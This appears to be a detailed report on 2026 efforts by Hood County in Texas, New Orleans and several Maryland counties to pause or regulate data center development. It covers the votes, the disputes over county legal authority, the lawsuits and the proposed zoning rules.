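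A bitcoin mine just outside Granbury has drawn complaints about constant noise since it was completed in 2022, according to Industrial Info Resources, a trade news service. The Dallas Observer reported that the noise comes from the mine's cooling fans. Cheryl Shadden, who lives nearby, led an unsuccessful effort in 2025 to incorporate the community of Mitchell Bend so that it could regulate the noise. When developers proposed the data centers, many residents urged commissioners not to repeat the mistake made with the mine.

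Laura and Brian Crawford, who own 118 acres next to the Comanche Circle site, helped turn a Facebook group into a nonprofit, Protect the Paluxy Valley. Its members filled the room on 13 January 2026, when the court took up Comanche Circle's concept plan. According to Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, a lawyer for the county, Blakely Fernandez, had advised that commissioners could deny the plan or approve it with or without conditions, but that state law gave them 30 days to act. The commissioners approved the plan on condition that Sailfish supply missing information on utilities and energy use. Eagle cast the only vote against.

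### What the pause would have done

On 30 December, the county's development commission, a citizen advisory group, had recommended a moratorium. The commissioners court postponed the question at the January meeting and took it up on 10 February. The draft order, Hood County Commissioners Court's *Approving Amendments to the Hood County Development Permit Regulations* (2026), was much broader than most of the Michigan pauses. It covered "Industrial Development," which included factories, warehouses, mining and power plants as well as data centers. For up to six months, county staff would have had to return any new concept plan, site development plan or permit application, along with the fee, while the county hired consultants to help rewrite its development rules.

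The pause would have exempted complete applications that the county had already received. That exemption may not have covered Comanche Circle's concept plan, because commissioners had approved it while information was still missing. Even if it did, Sailfish would have needed to file a site development plan, which staff could not have accepted during the pause. The order could therefore have delayed the project by some months, but it would not have given the county new grounds for refusing it.

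Hood County's draft would have let landowners request a waiver within ten days of having an application turned away. They would have had to show that their project was not an industrial development, or that the delay cost them a vested right or all economically viable use of their land. The waiver would have been available from the first day of the pause, whereas Marengo Township, Michigan, offers one only if its board extends the pause. This gave the draft a better defense against claims of an unconstitutional taking.

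The draft also listed ten possible findings, each with a box for the commissioners to check. Most of them concerned water: the watershed, the floodplain, wastewater, groundwater and the use of Lake Granbury for recreation. The draft emphasized water because the county was relying on a state law that gives it special powers to protect the lake.

### The first vote

So many people came to the meeting on 10 February that some had to listen from outside the doors. Many speakers raised concerns about water and the effects on rural communities near the Paluxy River. Some asked the court to extend the pause to a year. According to Texas Scorecard, resident John Smith told the court that neither Sailfish nor Pacifico Energy, the developer of another of the projects, had ever built a data center.

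Eight hours into the meeting, County Attorney Matt Mills read out a letter sent that day to Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton by two Republican legislators, Senator Paul Bettencourt of Houston and Representative Jared Patterson of Frisco. Its subject line was "Proposed Illegal County Moratorium on Development," the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. The legislators asked Paxton to "investigate" any county that tried to impose such a pause and to "explore any necessary legal actions." They also warned that the Senate committee on local government, which Bettencourt chairs, might propose "effective remedies" for private parties harmed when a county exceeds its legal powers. Commissioners could read that as a threat to let developers collect damages.

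Eagle called it "just a threat letter to us" and wondered who was behind it. Samuelson urged her colleagues to stand on principle. The court then voted down the pause.

The Tribune reported that momentum for the pause vanished once Mills read the letter, but the result might have been the same without it. Massingill and Andrews had argued throughout the meeting that the county had little authority over development and could not afford the lawsuits. If the letter changed a vote, it was probably Wilson's, and he did not respond to the Tribune's interview requests. All three voted the same way two weeks later.

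Two other Republican legislators took the residents' side that day. Representative David Cook, who was running for the state Senate seat that covers Hood County, said he was disappointed by the vote. About two hours later, Representative Shelby Slawson, whose House district includes the county, published a letter to Paxton arguing that Bettencourt and Patterson had overlooked the special law. Despite the warning, Van Zandt County unanimously adopted a moratorium on solar, wind and battery storage projects the next day, Texas Scorecard reported.

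### The second vote and the appeal to the state

On 23 February Hood County residents rode a bus for three hours to Austin and rallied outside the Capitol for a statewide moratorium. The county's own pause was back on the agenda the next morning. This time Andrews relayed the conclusion of a lawyer the county had hired to advise on development rules, "The short answer: no," and explained that the legislature had not given the county that authority (KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium*). He and Massingill also cited opinions from Mills and the Texas Association of Counties, which represents county governments. After the pause failed 3-2 for the second time, many in the audience chanted "resign, resign," according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County residents lose fight to temporarily pause data-center development*.

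The court then agreed to ask Paxton for a formal opinion on whether the county may pause development. It also passed a resolution urging Governor Greg Abbott to call a special legislative session on data centers. The vote was unanimous, according to KSST Radio's *Hood County Commissioners Reject Data Center Pause, Seek State Action Instead* (2026). The legislature was not otherwise due to meet until 2027.

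The resolution, largely copied from one that the state Republican executive committee had adopted that month, contains four requests. Developers should have to disclose their expected electricity and water demand before final approval. An independent party should assess each project's effects on the grid and regional water supplies. State agencies should set standards for data centers, such as efficient cooling or the use of reclaimed water. Counties and cities should have a meaningful say in decisions about land and resources.

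The Hood County Commissioners Court's *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* also declared "strong opposition" to more data centers anywhere in Texas until safeguards were in place. Three of the court's members had just rejected a six-month pause in their own county. The two positions are consistent if their objection to the pause was purely legal, since the state has the power they believed the county lacked. Abbott did not respond to the Tribune's questions about a special session. His spokesman said that data centers must already bring their own water and disconnect from the grid when Texans need the power.

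### Whether the county had the power

Both sides agreed that a Texas county has only the powers that state law expressly grants it and those that such a grant necessarily implies. The Texas Supreme Court has applied this rule in several cases, and even Slawson called her colleagues "technically correct" about it. Matthew Wilson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, told KERA News (2026) that counties are "entirely subservient to state government." The two sides disagreed about which powers the legislature had given Hood County.

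Bettencourt and Patterson relied partly on House Bill 2559, which Patterson wrote and Bettencourt sponsored in the Senate. The law has been in force since September 2025 and regulates how cities impose moratoria, limiting them to 180 days in total, according to Industrial Info Resources. The two legislators reasoned that if counties could also declare moratoria, the law would have covered them too. The omission is reasonable evidence that legislators did not think counties had a general power to pause development. It is weaker evidence about Hood County, because there was no need for a bill about cities to mention a special law for one county.

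The closest official guidance came from a dispute over solar farms. Commissioners in Franklin County, in northeast Texas, had adopted and then rescinded a 180-day moratorium on solar projects, and the county attorney asked whether such a moratorium would be valid. In the Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), Angela Colmenero, filling in for Paxton, concluded that a court would probably find it unenforceable. She wrote that state law gives counties authority over the construction and use of county roads, but that authority doesn't extend to a solar farm's other activities. Another statute lets counties "enforce" laws that protect public health, which she took to mean existing laws, not new ones that a county makes.

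Colmenero considered only those road and health provisions and expressly set aside counties' other regulatory powers. A footnote in her opinion cites Chapter 231 of the Local Government Code as a source of zoning authority for some counties. Hood County's special law is in that chapter, so the opinion does not settle the county's position. Slawson similarly argued that an attorney general's opinion cited by Bettencourt and Patterson was "inapplicable" to Hood County because the legislature had given the county its own authority. Such opinions are also not binding, and Gary Smith, a lawyer for Franklin County residents who opposed the solar farms, said they have "no legal effect whatsoever" (The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don't have the power to ban solar farms*).

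The special law is Subchapter K of Chapter 231, which legislators passed in 1999. It lets Hood County regulate development in its unincorporated areas to keep building from endangering the watershed of Lake Granbury and the Brazos River or interfering with recreation there. The county has regulated development under it since 2000. According to the draft moratorium, new rules could cover building size, the share of a lot that buildings occupy, and the design of roads, water supply and wastewater systems. Few Texas counties have this much authority outside city limits.

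Whether this includes the power to stop accepting applications is unsettled. The passages that supporters quoted authorize regulation but do not mention a moratorium. Supporters therefore needed to show that a pause was necessarily implied, perhaps by arguing that developers would otherwise rush to file under the old rules while the county wrote new ones. The county's lawyers did not accept that it had this power, and the supporters' argument became harder to make in March, when the court tightened its rules without a pause.

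Only a court or the legislature can settle the question. Mills's request to Paxton asks whether the county "may declare a moratorium on industrial development," according to the Texas Secretary of State, and interested parties had until 26 March to submit briefs. Delta County submitted similar questions about data centers, solar farms and batteries. An answer based on Subchapter K, which applies only to Hood, would not help Delta or other counties. *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026) reports that the county was still waiting on 11 August. No opinion appears to have been issued by early December.

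### Stricter rules and a rejected plan

The March rules apply to data centers, crypto mines, power plants, battery storage and other large industrial users. Developers must show that they have committed water supplies, describe all their power generation, including backup generators, and protect water quality. The court also cut the share of a property that buildings, parking lots and other structures may cover, from 50 percent to 10 percent. On a 2,100-acre site, that reduces the maximum from 1,050 acres to 210.

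All five members voted for the changes, including the three who had opposed the pause. Mills told them the rules were not "bulletproof" but were "stronger than the previous proposal," and they would not expire after six months. Matt Long, a member of the development commission who helped write them, admitted the aim was to make them strict enough that no more data centers would come. The remark may help a developer argue in court that protecting the lake was a pretext.

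At the same meeting the court reversed its approval of Fort Spunky, a data center that Pacifico Energy planned beside the Brazos River. Pacifico's concept plan had named a municipal utility district as the main source of water, but on 18 February the Acton Municipal Utility District's board unanimously refused to serve the project. Kevin Pratt, a Pacifico executive, said the company could use wells on the site, but the manager of the regional groundwater district told the court that his board would still have to approve them, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan*.

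Mills advised that a rejection would put the county "on the brink of immediate litigation." The commissioners rejected the plan anyway, 3-2, and Samuelson invited Pacifico to reapply once it had a definite water source. Pacifico sued about three weeks later. It argued that the county had no power to deny the project over water, asked a judge to block the decision and sought at least $250,000. The case was still pending in June.

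### Approvals, a dismissal and an appeal

On 26 May the court voted 3-0 to let Amazon Web Services proceed with Project Spectrum, a 21-building data center near the nuclear plant, after deciding that the company had met conditions set in January. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County OKs plans for Amazon data center* reported that Eagle and Samuelson were absent.

Comanche Circle came up for consideration again on 9 June. Hughes had written to the county in April that it had no power to require a concept plan. In a second letter, dated 1 June, he argued that Sailfish's concept plan met every requirement and that many of the January conditions belonged to the next stage of review. He said he would sue if the county did not approve the plan unconditionally. The county's outside lawyers largely agreed with him about the stages and advised that many of the engineering details residents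 wanted were not yet required.

Commissioners also had an example of the litigation risk in nearby Hill County, which had just rescinded its own moratorium after a developer sued. They approved Comanche Circle without conditions by three votes to one, with Samuelson voting no and Eagle absent. When a woman at the meeting implied that the commissioners were taking bribes, Mills shouted back, "Not a dime." Hughes stayed away, citing his safety, but posted comments on the livestream, including "Where do I get my reputation back?!" (KWBU's *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting* (2026)).

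After the approval, Sailfish still needed a site development plan before it could start building, with further reviews of water, wastewater, drainage and environmental effects. It also lost its expected source of power when the energy company NRG withdrew its air permit application for a 2-gigawatt gas plant. Opponents credited the roughly 11,000 mostly negative comments sent to the state regulator. NRG gave no reason, and the regulator had a backlog of hundreds of applications, so delay and rising equipment costs may have mattered as much. The concept plan is valid for two years, so Hughes has time to find another power supplier.

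The county had more success with Project Red and Project Yellow, two data centers proposed on 677 acres beside existing power plants. Commissioners twice postponed votes on them and demanded that the developers comply with the new rules. The developers, National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital, sued, arguing that state law requires a county to act on a development plan within 30 days and that their plans were automatically approved when the county missed that deadline. In July, District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the companies cannot bring it again in the same form.

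The county won by arguing that its concept plans are not on the statute's list of "development plans," which includes plats, site plans and land development applications (KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026)). That argument appears to conflict with Fernandez's advice to commissioners in January that state law allowed them 30 days to act on a concept plan. If the ruling stands, the county can take longer to decide on a concept plan without triggering automatic approval. For an individual project, that delay could work much like the pause the commissioners had refused to adopt.

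The developers appealed to the state's Second Court of Appeals in Fort Worth. *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*, from Texas Policy Research, a think tank that favors limited government, describes the dismissal as a narrow decision that did not broadly expand county authority over data centers. That is a fair reading, since Bufkin's ruling concerned a deadline and he was not asked to decide whether a county has the power to declare a moratorium. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December.

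The disputes also spread to Granbury, where residents angry about Project Patriot petitioned to recall the mayor and four council members. The city rejected the petitions, and in August residents asked the Fort Worth appeals court to order the elections (Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *Granbury residents sue to revive recall effort over data centers*). In the county government, Massingill chose not to seek another term. Mark Lowrey, who ran unopposed to succeed him, calls himself "a solid no" on data centers. Massingill cast one of the three votes against the pause, so Lowrey could reverse the result if the other votes stay the same, but he would still face the same doubts about the county's authority.

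### What Texas cities could do

Texas cities have the zoning power that counties mostly lack. San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, used it to prohibit new data centers anywhere in the city, citing electricity, water, land use and effects on neighborhoods. A similar ban in Michigan would be open to a claim of exclusionary zoning.

On 11 February, the day after Hood County's first vote, Fort Worth's city council postponed a decision on rezoning land for a proposed $10 billion data center because of concerns about resources, land use and power. Several council members later called for a temporary pause while the city rewrote its rules on cooling systems, noise and distances from neighboring property, and the council scheduled a vote on a moratorium for 11 August. State law expressly allows cities to stop accepting development applications during a moratorium, so Fort Worth, unlike Hood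 County, did not need a special watershed law to consider one.

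## New Orleans' one-year ban

On 28 January 2026, two weeks before Hood County's first vote, the New Orleans City Council voted 6-0 to block new data centers throughout the city for a year. Unlike most Texas counties, New Orleans has citywide zoning, but its ordinance did not mention data centers. The council therefore paused them and, at the same meeting, ordered a study of how to define them. In early December the pause was still in force, and two council members had proposed permanent rules that would ban large centers and allow smaller ones case by case.

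### The proposal on Read Boulevard

MS Solar Grid Data, a company formed in early 2024 that aims to build solar-powered data centers, wanted a site near Interstate 10 and Read Boulevard in New Orleans East, a largely Black and residential part of the city. In December 2025 it held the neighborhood meeting that the city requires before a developer applies for a zoning change. Its letter to neighbors described a "two-phase commercial technology data center" on two plots, which the company wanted rezoned from single-family housing to commercial use, according to WTOP's *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year*.

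Because the company had submitted no plans, neither residents nor officials knew how much electricity or water the center would use. Dawn Hebert, who leads a neighborhood advisory committee in New Orleans East, told the council that the company had not answered people's calls. Nobody from the company came to the meeting. Audacy's *Moreno staunchly opposed to data center construction* reported that Mayor Helena Moreno declared her opposition on Instagram and complained that "the first I even heard about it was in a newspaper article."

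Residents expected the center to strain the grid and the water supply, bring noise and light pollution, and lower property values. The company had given them no figures for the project, so the debate often turned to Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion data center under construction in Richland Parish, in northeast Louisiana. The utility Entergy has to build three power plants to supply Hyperion, and vehicle crashes in the area have risen by 600 percent since construction began. Hyperion will use more power than all of New Orleans, so it was a poor comparison for a center on two residential plots.

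The environmental-justice argument depended less on the center's size. Council member Lesli Harris said that data centers "are often placed in Black and Brown communities" and bring environmental, economic and health harms. The Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, a research and advocacy group, said that New Orleans East had long been a "sacrifice zone" for industrial projects that benefit corporations and leave Black residents with the health risks. It called the moratorium "a small victory" and asked the city for health and environmental assessments, and for zoning that keeps industrial facilities out of residential areas. Even a small data center would have conflicted with the zoning request, because the company wanted to build on land zoned for houses.

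Supporters of the project said the council had voted against jobs, prosperity and the future, according to WRNO's *New Orleans City Council Bans Development Of Data Centers* (2026). The project would have brought some construction work, but probably few permanent jobs. Meta expects even Hyperion, a far larger center, to employ only 500 people once it opens, compared with more than 5,000 during construction.

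Hours after the vote, the developer withdrew his zoning permit, citing the moratorium, according to WWNO's *New Orleans City Council bans data center development for a year* (2026). It isn't clear what he withdrew, because Robert Rivers, executive director of the City Planning Commission, had just told the council that the commission had received no application. The filing may have been with another city office. The company said it would build in another parish instead.

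### What the two motions did

Council President JP Morrell and Jason Hughes, whose district includes the site, sponsored both motions. The New Orleans City Council (2026) published statements of support from all seven members, although only six voted.

Motion M-26-62 directed the City Planning Commission to hold a public hearing on how to define data centers, server farms and cryptocurrency mines in the zoning ordinance, which districts should allow them, and what standards they should meet on matters such as density, soundproofing and safety.

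Motion M-26-63 directed the commission to consider an interim zoning district, a temporary rule that blocks a use while planners study permanent rules. The district covered the whole city and stopped officials from issuing occupational licenses and approvals for data centers for one year. The city charter allows one extension of 180 days. The definition of a data center set no minimum size for stand-alone centers and excluded only server rooms of less than 2,000 square feet that serve another business on the same site.

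In New Orleans the pause applied from the day of the motion, months before the council adopted an ordinance. Normally the commission would first hold its hearing on an interim district, and the council would then create the district by ordinance. The early start kept developers from rushing to file applications during the hearings. Relying on a motion instead of an ordinance carried some legal risk, but the one known developer had left, so nobody had an obvious reason to sue.

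### Why the council wanted a definition first

"In order to ban data centers you have to define them," Morrell told the meeting. The city's Department of Safety and Permits had found that the zoning ordinance did not list data centers as a use. Developers could still apply under the nearest existing category and describe the building as an office full of computers. The Read Boulevard project had been called a "prefabricated office building for computers," according to Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban*. Morrell also wanted to avoid a repeat of short-term rentals. The city had regulated those only after they became widespread, then fought over them in court for years. Like New Orleans, boards in Michigan and Maryland used their pauses to write definitions.

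Some opponents of the project distrusted this approach. Osarumwense Adun argued that once the zoning ordinance had a category for data centers, this council or a later one could permit them when the pause ended. Angelle Bradford Rosenberg, who chairs the Sierra Club's Delta Chapter, asked why the council didn't simply ban them, and worried that the appeals process would let projects through. Morrell replied that city law requires an appeals process and that there was no hidden way around the pause. The exchange ended with Morrell calling her "obstinate" and Bradford Rosenberg calling the council members "jerks."

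The council needed a definition to close the office loophole, but it could have asked the commission to attach a citywide prohibition to that definition. It chose a more open question instead. One recital in M-26-62 states that some kinds of data center "could be permitted, subject to appropriate zoning controls," but Morrell told the meeting that the council would create a process "to actively prohibit" data centers. The rules city planners drafted six months later were closer to the recital.

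### The planning commission's study

Officials expected the process to take four to five months, but it took much longer. On 24 March members of the public told the planning commission that they opposed allowing data centers at all, and the commission postponed its decision for a month. On 23 April the council gave the commission another six months, noting in its motion that the pause would keep new data centers out in the meantime.

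City planners used the time to set up a working group, which met in May, June and July. It included several city departments, the council, Entergy and the Sewerage and Water Board. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, had asked for community representation, but the list of participants shows none. The Alliance did meet with the planners and sent them a position paper. Its recommendations, published in July, included special electricity rates for large computing customers, no new fossil-fuel power and a right to shut data centers down in emergencies (AAE, 2026).

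The planners' main difficulty was that zoning deals with local effects such as noise, traffic and appearance, while the worst effects of a large data center fall on regional power and water systems. The New Orleans City Planning Commission's *City Planning Commission Staff Report* (2026) proposed that Entergy, the water board and the council's utility regulatory office review every project before the developer applies. A Michigan township would struggle to copy this because it has no authority over its electric utility.

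The planners also concluded that a data center's effects grow with its size, so they proposed four categories:

| Category | Largest floor area | Most power | Where the city would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | 2,000 sq ft, and no more than a quarter of the main use | No set limit | Alongside the business it serves |
| Small | 20,000 sq ft | 5 MW | Many commercial, industrial and downtown districts, case by case |
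| Medium | 100,000 sq ft | 20 MW | Industrial districts and one downtown district, case by case |
| Large or hyperscale | Above 100,000 sq ft | Above 20 MW | Nowhere |

As drafted, the ban on large centers left a gap because it covered only those that exceeded both 100,000 square feet and 20 megawatts. A 60,000-square-foot building that used 30 megawatts would be too small for the ban but would use too much power to count as medium. The city could still argue that the building fit no permitted category, but Morrell had wanted to avoid that kind of dispute.

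Every data center would have to be at least 500 feet from residentially zoned land. Operators could generate power on site only as backup, and they would need new approval to expand or to use more electricity or water. The distance requirement would probably have ruled out the Read Boulevard site, which adjoins a residential neighborhood.

The planners did not recommend a complete ban, partly because New Orleans already has data centers. They found listings for at least four in downtown office buildings, under the names of three companies, but could not learn their size or power use. One of the companies, Lumen, said its facilities mainly route traffic between networks, and compared them to "an airport hub for data." The planners thought small centers could fill empty offices. They worried mainly that data centers employ fewer people than most businesses, which would make downtown streets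 less lively.

The commission seemed ready to approve the recommendations on 28 July, but a procedural problem delayed the vote until 25 August, according to Axios' *New Orleans to consider data centers' future within city* (2026).

### The permanent rules and the end of the pause

On 3 December the council outlined permanent rules from Hughes and Morrell that were stricter than the planners' draft. They would ban data centers larger than 80,000 square feet and allow none by right. Each smaller project would go through at least four public meetings, and the city's electric and water utilities would have to testify there about the demands it would place on them. The 500-foot distance from homes would remain. A joint council committee was due to hear public comments on 10 December, and the full council would vote later, according to *New Orleans council proposes ban on large data centers* (Mckendry,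 2026).

These rules would keep out anything like Hyperion, but they fall short of the complete ban that many residents asked for in January. A cap on floor area is also an imprecise way to limit electricity use. At the 200 to 400 watts per square foot typical of hyperscale buildings, an 80,000-square-foot center would draw 16 to 32 megawatts, as much as roughly 13,000 to 26,000 homes. Protecting the grid would therefore depend heavily on the utility review.

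The pause's end date is less clear. M-26-63 set a term of one year from 28 January 2026, and a 180-day extension would carry it to late July 2027. But the planners wrote that the year would begin only when the council adopted the interim district by ordinance. Mckendry dates the council's adoption of temporary restrictions to August, so the pause would then end in August 2027. Axios also expected in August that the pause would last until the middle of 2027. A developer could argue that the year ended in January, but the council could respond by voting for the extension. The pause is therefore unlikely to lapse in January 2027, and permanent rules will probably replace it before the summer.

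### St. Charles and Ascension parishes

St. Charles Parish, just west of New Orleans, rejected a similar pause. The sponsors wanted 12 months to write rules on the design, size, location and operation of data centers. The parish council cut the proposal to eight months and then voted it down 5-3 on 6 April, according to *Louisiana Moratoria* (2026).

The inventory does not give the opponents' reasons, but the circumstances suggest some. The official minutes name no project, and local reporting described the measure as proactive, so members were under less pressure than the New Orleans council had been. Shortening the pause did not win a majority, which suggests its length was not the main objection. The parish president also indicated that a data center zoning ordinance would come back to the council, so members who wanted regulation could vote against the pause and still expect to get rules.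 Without a pause, however, a developer could apply before those rules passed.

Unlike the city, Ascension Parish, between New Orleans and Baton Rouge, drafted an ordinance on data centers and other high-impact development before imposing a moratorium. On 26 October, its council voted unanimously to set the draft aside and impose a moratorium of roughly 90 days. Members wanted time to visit data centers and talk to officials in places that have them, according to *Ascension Parish tables data center ordinance as officials seek more answers* (Arceneaux, 2026). The ordinance is due back before the council on 21 January 2027.

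## Maryland's county pauses

On 2 February 2026, the Baltimore County Council voted unanimously to pause new data centers, five days after New Orleans blocked them. Maryland counties can zone land, so the council did not face the question of authority that divided Hood County. The inventory *Maryland Moratoria* (2026), current to April, lists enacted pauses only in Baltimore County and Prince George's County. By late September, at least ten of the state's 23 counties had a pause, as did the separate city of Baltimore, and Harford County had banned data centers.

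### Baltimore County's change of mind

In August 2024 the Baltimore County Council passed a law allowing data centers. It set rules on noise and landscaping and confined the centers to the southeast and southwest corners of the county, where many residents are poor or belong to minority groups, according to The BayNet (2026), a Maryland news site. Pat Young, the councilman who later sponsored the pause, recalled picturing "a 1990s data center. How big could it be?"

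Late in 2025, residents learned of plans for a 42-acre, 150-megawatt data center on the site of a vacant Social Security complex in Woodlawn, in Young's district. At full load, it would use as much electricity as about 120,000 homes. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, some residents objected that Woodlawn is a majority-minority area that already bears more than its share of environmental harm.

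Young's Bill 3-26 stopped officials from accepting or approving development plans, zoning petitions and permits for data centers anywhere in the county. It applied retroactively from 5 January, the day he introduced it, so developers gained nothing by filing while the council debated. The backdating probably affected nobody, since no developer had applied before the vote. But Security Land & Development's lawyer, Christopher Mudd, had told the council a week earlier that the company was nearing an agreement with an operator for its Woodlawn project.

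Mudd, several labor unions, trade organizations and the Maryland Tech Council, an industry association, asked for a shorter pause. Councilman Izzy Patoka proposed ending it on 30 August, but his amendment failed 5-2. Patoka and a colleague, David Marks, also sponsored a bill to repeal the 2024 law. The repeal would leave the county's zoning with no rules on where data centers could go, a gap similar to the one that worried the New Orleans council. The county would therefore need replacement rules before its pause ended.

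Carroll County, northwest of Baltimore, was considering a similar pause that week. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, later reported that Carroll had deferred data center development, though *Maryland Moratoria* has no entry for the county.

### Working out when the pause would end

Under Bill 3-26, Baltimore County's pause would end on 1 January 2027 or 90 days after the county's Planning Board submitted a report on how to regulate data centers, whichever came first. The report was due by 1 October, and submitting it that day would have ended the pause on 30 December. The January date would have applied only if the report was more than two days late. If the board had submitted the report on 17 September, the day it was scheduled to vote, the pause would have ended on 16 December.

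This schedule suited a council that wanted to move quickly, but it overlapped with an election. Voters were due to elect a larger council in November, and the new members would take office in December. The outgoing council would have had to write complicated rules in its last weeks or leave its successors only days to do it. Marks told The Banner (2026) that "a lame-duck council probably shouldn't be rushing through it."

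A county task force presented a 51-page draft of the report to the Planning Board on 16 July. It recommended that the county:

- limit data centers mainly to industrial areas, and keep them off farmland and at least 750 feet from homes
- end by-right approval, and require an extra public meeting before a developer submits a concept plan
- make developers show that utilities have enough capacity, minimize their water use and sign agreements on environmental harm
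- refuse them county financial incentives
- send any project in an overburdened or underserved community to an administrative law judge for individual review.

The last recommendation might well apply to Woodlawn. The proposed distance from homes is 750 feet, compared with 500 feet in New Orleans' proposed rules.

Marks first planned to extend the pause by six months, then joined colleagues in proposing an end date of December 2027. Seven of the nine Democratic candidates for the council had already called for a one-year extension. Kelly Schulz, who heads the Maryland Tech Council, told WMAR-2 News that members could not justify another moratorium before receiving the board's report. Her objection had some merit, since the report was supposed to identify what rules the council needed and how hard they would be to write, but submitting it would also start the 90-day countdown.

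The council passed the one-year extension on 22 September (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). The pause can now last through the end of 2027, according to CBS News (2026, *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027*). The council elected in November 2026 therefore has about a year to decide which of the recommendations to adopt.

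### Montgomery County's 25-megawatt threshold

Montgomery County, which borders Washington, D.C., considered permanent rules before adding a pause. On 20 January, the county council took up its *Zoning Text Amendment No. 26-01* (2026). The BayNet reported that the proposal would allow data centers only in industrial zones and only after a public hearing, and would set standards for landscaping, lighting, noise and distance from property lines.

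The council held a hearing on the amendment on 24 February. A developer was already seeking permits for a data center at a former coal plant on the Potomac River in Dickerson. In written testimony, Bethesda resident Carrell put that project's water use at 2 million gallons a day and pointed out that the county had no zoning code for this land use (Carrell, 2026, *Testimony on ZTA 26-01 Data Center Commercial Uses*).

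County Executive Marc Elrich wanted stricter rules than those in the amendment. In January he had proposed that data centers supply at least 80 percent of their own energy and meet tighter limits on pollution and noise from diesel generators. He based much of his proposal on reports from Frederick and Prince George's counties. He also asked the council for a six-month pause while it considered the changes.

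In June Elrich imposed a six-month pause on permits himself. Councilmember Marilyn Balcombe told reporters that the pause meant "we work harder" on regulations (WTOP, 2026). A month later Balcombe and two colleagues argued in a memo, *Data Center Legislation* (Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, 2026), that the council should enact a moratorium too. They wanted more time to develop safeguards for hyperscale sites and wanted everyone involved to know the rules in the meantime.

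Council members disagreed mainly about the length of the pause. Evan Glass wanted six months, and Will Jawando wanted two years. The Banner (2026) reported that a committee settled on 18 months as a compromise and that the council adopted it on 28 July. If the 18 months run from the day of the vote, the pause will end in late January 2028.

The council's pause covers any building or group of buildings with a projected "aggregate monthly electricity demand" of at least 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 homes use. Counting grouped buildings together keeps a developer from avoiding the pause by splitting a large campus into small centers. The wording is imprecise because megawatts measure the rate of electricity use at a given moment, not the total used over a month. The threshold could therefore refer to either the month's peak demand or its average.

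### Prince George's County and the Landover Mall

Prince George's County, east of Washington, had made approval especially easy. A 2020 law allowed data centers by right in most zoning districts, so a project needed no public hearing. A similar approach had made Loudoun County, in neighboring Virginia, the center of the industry.

In 2024, a developer won approval for a $5 billion project to build 4.1 million square feet of data centers on the 90-acre site of the former Landover Mall, before most neighbors knew about the plan. By July 2026, almost 24,000 people had signed a petition against it.

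The county council responded in April 2025 by creating a 20-member task force to study energy demand, costs to taxpayers, air and water quality, and the effects on daily life, including open space and views.

On September 12, 2025, County Executive Aisha Braveboy ordered staff to stop accepting or processing permit applications for large data centers until the end of the year, according to The BayNet's *Prince George's County Pauses Data Center Development Amid Growing Debate* (2025). On September 16, the council adopted a resolution, CR-098-2025, that separately paused preliminary plans of subdivision, an earlier stage at which a developer lays out how it will divide the land. The council's pause was to last 180 days, or until it passed comprehensive legislation.

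The task force's final report came out in November and ran to 462 pages. It accepted that the county would have data centers but wanted much more control over them. Its recommendations included:

- a "special exception" for every data center, which would guarantee a public hearing
- zoning that keeps data centers away from neighborhoods and environmentally sensitive land
- agreements in which developers promise benefits to the community.

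Council member Wala Blegay, who served on the task force, told the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025), "We really don't want what happened in Landover to ever happen again."

The council did not turn the recommendations into law, and its 180-day pause expired in mid-March 2026. Braveboy, however, kept extending her permit hold. She extended it to 30 April in an order of 23 January 2026, and later to 30 September. The hold, originally set for less than four months, therefore lasted more than a year.

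On 7 July the council voted for a much longer pause. Its resolution bars the planning department from considering or approving data center applications for up to two years, or until the council passes legislation. Council Chair Krystal Oriadha, a sponsor, supports a complete ban and called the pause a compromise, The Banner reported. Tim Adams voted against the resolution because of the pause's length, and some other members abstained.

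Alexander Austin, who leads the county's Chamber of Commerce, also thought two years was too long, since the council had already spent "an enormous amount of time studying the issue." He was right that a lack of information was no longer the main obstacle. The council had held the task force's report for almost eight months, and the delay now had more to do with members' disagreement about whether to allow data centers at all. A report commissioned by the Maryland Tech Council, which wants data centers built, estimated that a project like Landover would bring the county nearly $20 million a year.

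The disagreement continued after the vote. In July the county's planning board took no position on a proposal to allow data centers in two more zones, neither of which includes the Landover site. Opponents told the board it made no sense to open new areas before the county had adequate rules, according to The Banner. Council member Shayla Adams-Stafford, whose district includes Landover, was drafting a bill based on the task force's recommendations.

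The Landover project was on hold in July because of Braveboy's order. The council's resolution restricts the planning department, but the project may already be past much of that department's review. If Braveboy let her order lapse on 30 September, the developer could argue that the county must process its permits.

Harford County passed its permanent ban a month before the July vote, but Spotlight PA (2026) described Prince George's as the most restrictive jurisdiction in Maryland when it reported on that vote.

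### Frederick County's blocked referendum

Frederick County, northwest of Washington, already had three completed hyperscale data centers and four under construction, the most of any Maryland county, The Banner reported. They are part of Quantum Frederick, a development near the village of Adamstown. One analysis projected that its construction would generate $24.5 billion in economic output, which measures business activity, not county tax revenue.

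In December 2025 the Frederick County Council voted 5-2 for a data center overlay, a set of special rules added to an area's existing zoning. The ordinance let developers keep building data centers in an area north of Adamstown but barred new ones from the rest of the county.

Revenue was part of the case for the overlay. At the same meeting, the council heard testimony on a proposal to ask state legislators for a personal property tax on data centers. The tax would apply to equipment, mostly servers, so a county could keep collecting it after construction ended. Jerry Donald, who voted against the overlay with Steve McKay, was not persuaded by the revenue argument. "But what's your way of life worth?" he asked, according to WFMD's *Frederick County Council Approves Data Centers Overlay Bill*.

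Opponents formed the Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee to put the ordinance on the November 2026 ballot, where voters could have overturned it. At the end of June, the Maryland Supreme Court ruled that the ordinance could not appear on the ballot, which left the council's decision in place.

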